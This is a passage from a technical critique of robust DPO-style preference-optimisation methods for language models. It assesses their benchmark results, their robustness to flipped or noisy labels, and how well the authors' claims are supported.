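This is hard to read as robustness, because a robust method should lose little when noise is added, whereas DPO-PRO gained 28.6 points. If the judge is unanimous on a pair, then without noise $q$ is 1, the chi-squared penalty is zero, and DPO-PRO has the same loss as DPO. With a flip rate of 0.3, $q$ becomes 0.7 and the best margin falls to 0.22. If most pairs were like this, the two methods should have had similar results without noise, and the noisy run should have left DPO-PRO close to its reference model. The results without noise were clearly not similar, so either the judge was often divided or something other than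 the penalty affected the results. As on UltraFeedback, there is also no result for the reference model. If it would have won 60% of these comparisons, a result of 63.9% would mean very little.

The same model also provided the labels and judged the results, so the test does not show whether health workers would prefer the policies. Kim and colleagues state that they kept the learning rate the same as on UltraFeedback, but the rate in their list of settings is ten times higher for this task.

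The paper also presents two pairs of outputs as evidence that DPO-PRO interprets instructions more cautiously. Asked to favour young and elderly women, DPO produced a function that also rewarded low education and low income. DPO-PRO's function left out income but still rewarded low education, which the instruction did not mention. Asked to favour midday calls to women registered through an NGO, DPO included the slots starting at 10:30 and 12:30, while DPO-PRO included only the 12:30 slot. The penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from the reference, so nothing in it favours narrow interpretations. Two selected examples cannot show that it makes the model more cautious.

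Kim and colleagues also compare DPO-PRO with the Decision Language Model, an earlier method that repeatedly simulates a reward function and has a language model revise it. The earlier method won 35.5% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 32.2%, with standard errors of about five points. Measured against reward functions that people had written, the earlier method scored 6,073 and DPO-PRO scored 5,687. This 6% gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so calling the results "comparable", as Kim and colleagues do, slightly overstates DPO-PRO's performance. But the earlier method needs more computation as the number of women grows, while DPO-PRO generates its reward function only once. Any fine-tuned model would have this advantage, including one trained with ordinary DPO.

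### The label penalty on its own

TPO's experiments allow a cleaner test because Jian and Yang also ran each part of the method separately. They built a benchmark from short texts labelled by emotion, following earlier tests like those Xu and colleagues used for WDPO. The model generates eight completions from the first four tokens of a text. A reward function scores each completion as 0.2 times its anger score plus 0.8 times its fear score, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring completions become a training pair.

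Four test sets differ from the training data. The first gives equal shares to six clusters of examples, whose shares of the training data ranged from 3% to 40%. The second replaces at most one word of each prompt with a synonym. The third swaps the weights on anger and fear, and the fourth combines all three changes. The table gives Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy, the percentage of test pairs it ranks correctly, averaged over three training runs.

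| Method | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 81.80 | 83.17 | 82.93 | 82.60 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.81 | 81.65 | 82.75 | 82.24 | 81.27 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 82.72 | 85.08 | 84.01 | 84.21 |
| TPO, label penalty only | 85.64 | 82.77 | 84.30 | 83.28 | 83.24 |
| TPO, prompt shifts only | 85.93 | 82.84 | 84.69 | 85.02 | 84.37 |
| TPO, all parts | 86.95 | 84.61 | 85.47 | 85.44 | 85.25 |

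When preferences change, the label penalty alone improves on DPO by 0.35 points. The standard deviation between runs is 0.49 for DPO and 0.10 for the penalty, so three runs are too few to rule out chance. The penalty is designed for this shift but gains less on it than on the other three. Perturbing the prompts gains 2.09 points on the same test, even though that test does not shift the prompts. Most of the full method's 2.51-point improvement therefore seems to come from something other than the label penalty. On Llama-3.2-1B, the accuracies under the preference shift are 86.91 for DPO, 87.40 for the label penalty and 88.25 for the full method.

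The design limits how much the penalty can matter. Jian and Yang pair the best of eight completions with the worst and discard pairs with nearly equal rewards, so few weak preferences remain. The shift in preferences is also mild. A DPO model trained on the old weights still ranks 83% of the new pairs correctly, so most pairs have the same winner under both sets of weights.

Accuracy is also limited because it depends only on which response the model ranks higher. If a penalty halved every margin, accuracy would not change. The win rates on UltraFeedback do not directly measure confidence either, so neither metric can replace a comparison of $\sigma(m)$ with held-out votes.

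### Deliberately false labels

Jian and Yang also trained Llama-3.2-1B on data with 10% to 40% of the labels reversed. In one version of the test they reversed random pairs, and in the other the pairs with the largest differences in reward, where a false label is most misleading. They used only TPO's label penalty and chose its radius from 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 using clean validation data.

rDPO did best under random flips, the case it was designed for, even though its assumed flip rate was at most 0.2. The label penalty generally beat ordinary DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When the attack targeted the clearest pairs, Dr. DPO did well at low poisoning rates, but the label penalty beat every other method at higher rates.

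Jian and Yang suggest that the penalty helps here because it limits large margins. That is plausible, although the penalty on a reversed pair applies only once the model has started to favour the response that the false label marks as better.

rDPO was less successful in the conference paper by Kim and colleagues, where it trailed DPO on Phi-3-mini at every flip rate. Differences in what was measured may explain this. Noise correction increases margins, which can help a model rank pairs correctly when labels flip at random, but smaller margins seem to do better in the conference results.

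### The other robust methods in new hands

These experiments also provide some outside evidence on WDPO and Dr. DPO, which neither Kim and colleagues nor Jian and Yang invented. On the emotion benchmark, WDPO beat DPO under all four shifts with Qwen2.5-0.5B. This benefit did not carry over to Llama-3.2-1B, where WDPO trailed DPO under all four shifts and on the unshifted data. Under the preference shift, its accuracy was 85.28, compared with 86.91 for DPO. Dr. DPO trailed DPO in every average on both models, but it was designed for false labels, and these training sets contained no deliberate ones.

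The rows that Kim and colleagues label Dr. DPO describe KLDPO if their code follows the formula in their appendices, which is the KL worst case at a fixed temperature, not the published Dr. DPO loss. The workshop results fit the published loss somewhat better, because the method loses only 0.26 points at a flip rate of 0.3, whereas KLDPO should give the false labels extra weight. Kim and colleagues also trained with two pairs per device at a time. If the code computes the weights within each of these small batches, as is common, either version can only shift weight between two examples, so this is a weak test of both.

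### Larger models and general benchmarks

No model in these tests has more than eight billion parameters. On the emotion benchmark, the full TPO method improved average accuracy over the four shifts by 2.57 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 3.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, 1.11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 5.24 for Llama-3.2-3B. The gains do not shrink with size over this range, but they reflect all three parts of the method together.

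In a separate test, Jian and Yang isolated the label penalty by varying the label radius while keeping the other parts of TPO in place. They trained three Llama models of up to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The average scores below are computed from their results.

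| Model | DPO | TPO, label radius 0 | Smaller positive radius | Larger positive radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.30 | 28.60 | 28.77 (0.01) | 28.57 (0.05) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.47 | 37.97 | 37.80 (0.01) | 38.20 (0.05) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.80 | 42.40 | 42.98 (0.005) | 42.12 (0.01) |

The label penalty changes the average score by between −0.28 and +0.58 points, with no consistent direction. The largest differences are on instruction following, where the better of the two positive radii, 0.005 and 0.01, raises the score by 2.3 points in the 1B model, 2.1 in the 3B model and 2.0 in the 8B model. Both radii produce this gain in the 1B model, but only 0.01 does in the 3B model, and only 0.005 does in the 8B model. The gain in the 8B model is more likely to be variation between runs, because a radius of 0.005 changes the slope of the loss just above a margin of zero only from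 −0.5 to −0.495, and the loss for a hard label is lowest at a margin of 5.3.

The penalty does no visible damage to general ability at these radii. With the 1B model, average scores on the six benchmarks ranged from 28.00 for WDPO to 28.95 for Dr. DPO. The penalty also adds little training time. On two H100 processors, the full TPO method added 14.9 minutes to a DPO run with the same model, and the label penalty accounted for about one of those minutes.
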